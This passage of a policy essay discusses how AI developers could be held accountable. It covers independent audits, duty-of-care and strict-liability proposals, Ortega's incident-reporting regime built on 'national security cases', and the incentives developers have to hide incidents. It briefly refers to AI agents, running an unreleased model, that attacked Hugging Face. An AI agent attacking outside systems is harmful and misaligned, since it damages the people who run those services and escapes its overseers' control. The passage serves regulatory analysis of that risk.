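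An auditor needs independent evidence to discover that a developer's account is false. Ernst & Young approved the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, for years before it emerged in 2020 that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably did not exist. An AI auditor who relied on logs that the developer selected could make a similar mistake. Bommasani and colleagues therefore favour evaluation by people with no commercial ties to the developer and legal protection for researchers whom companies might otherwise ban for testing their models.

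SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Such a duty covers even a developer that makes no promises, a case that disclosure law handles badly. But a court would have to decide what reasonable care means for a new technology. Published frameworks and incident reports would help, because a judge could use them to compare developers' precautions.

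Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed strict liability for some AI harms, with punitive damages for risks too large to insure. Victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless, but they would still have to know whose model caused the damage, and Hugging Face at first did not know. A catastrophe could also cost more than the developer can pay, so the law might have to require insurance.

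### Reports that trigger government powers

In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes giving the government power to act on a report. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would have to write a "national security case" explaining why the model was not dangerous. The developer might claim that the model could not help someone without cybersecurity training find and exploit software flaws in realistic conditions. Any event that weakened the claim would count as an incident, even if nobody was hurt.

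The developer would have 24 hours after discovering an incident to tell a government agency, which could coordinate an emergency response. The agency could then test the model, inspect documents and find the cause. It could also require every relevant developer to fix the same weakness, so a failure at one company could improve safety at all of them.

Ortega's proposal covers only models that a company has released to the public. It would not have covered most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not released the model they ran on. Ortega notes that developers could write such cases for internal use too, and after 2026 that looks like the more urgent use. The agency would also need power to reject a weak case, because otherwise a developer could reduce its reportable incidents by making fewer claims.

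Parts of such a system already exist. California's DMV could take Cruise's driverless cars off the road because Cruise needed a permit to run them. No American frontier developer needs a similar permit to train a model. The European Commission can order a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or recall a general-purpose model, although an incident report does not automatically trigger these powers.

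Stronger powers also give companies more reason to hide incidents. Suppose reporting an incident would lead to a 30-day suspension of a developer's main model, which earns $100 million a day. Reporting would cost the developer $3 billion. If a hidden incident had a 20 per cent chance of coming out, the penalty for hiding it, on top of the suspension, would have to exceed $12 billion to make reporting cheaper. A law could lower that figure by having regulators normally respond to a prompt report with an investigation, and suspend the model only if the danger continued or the developer had concealed it.
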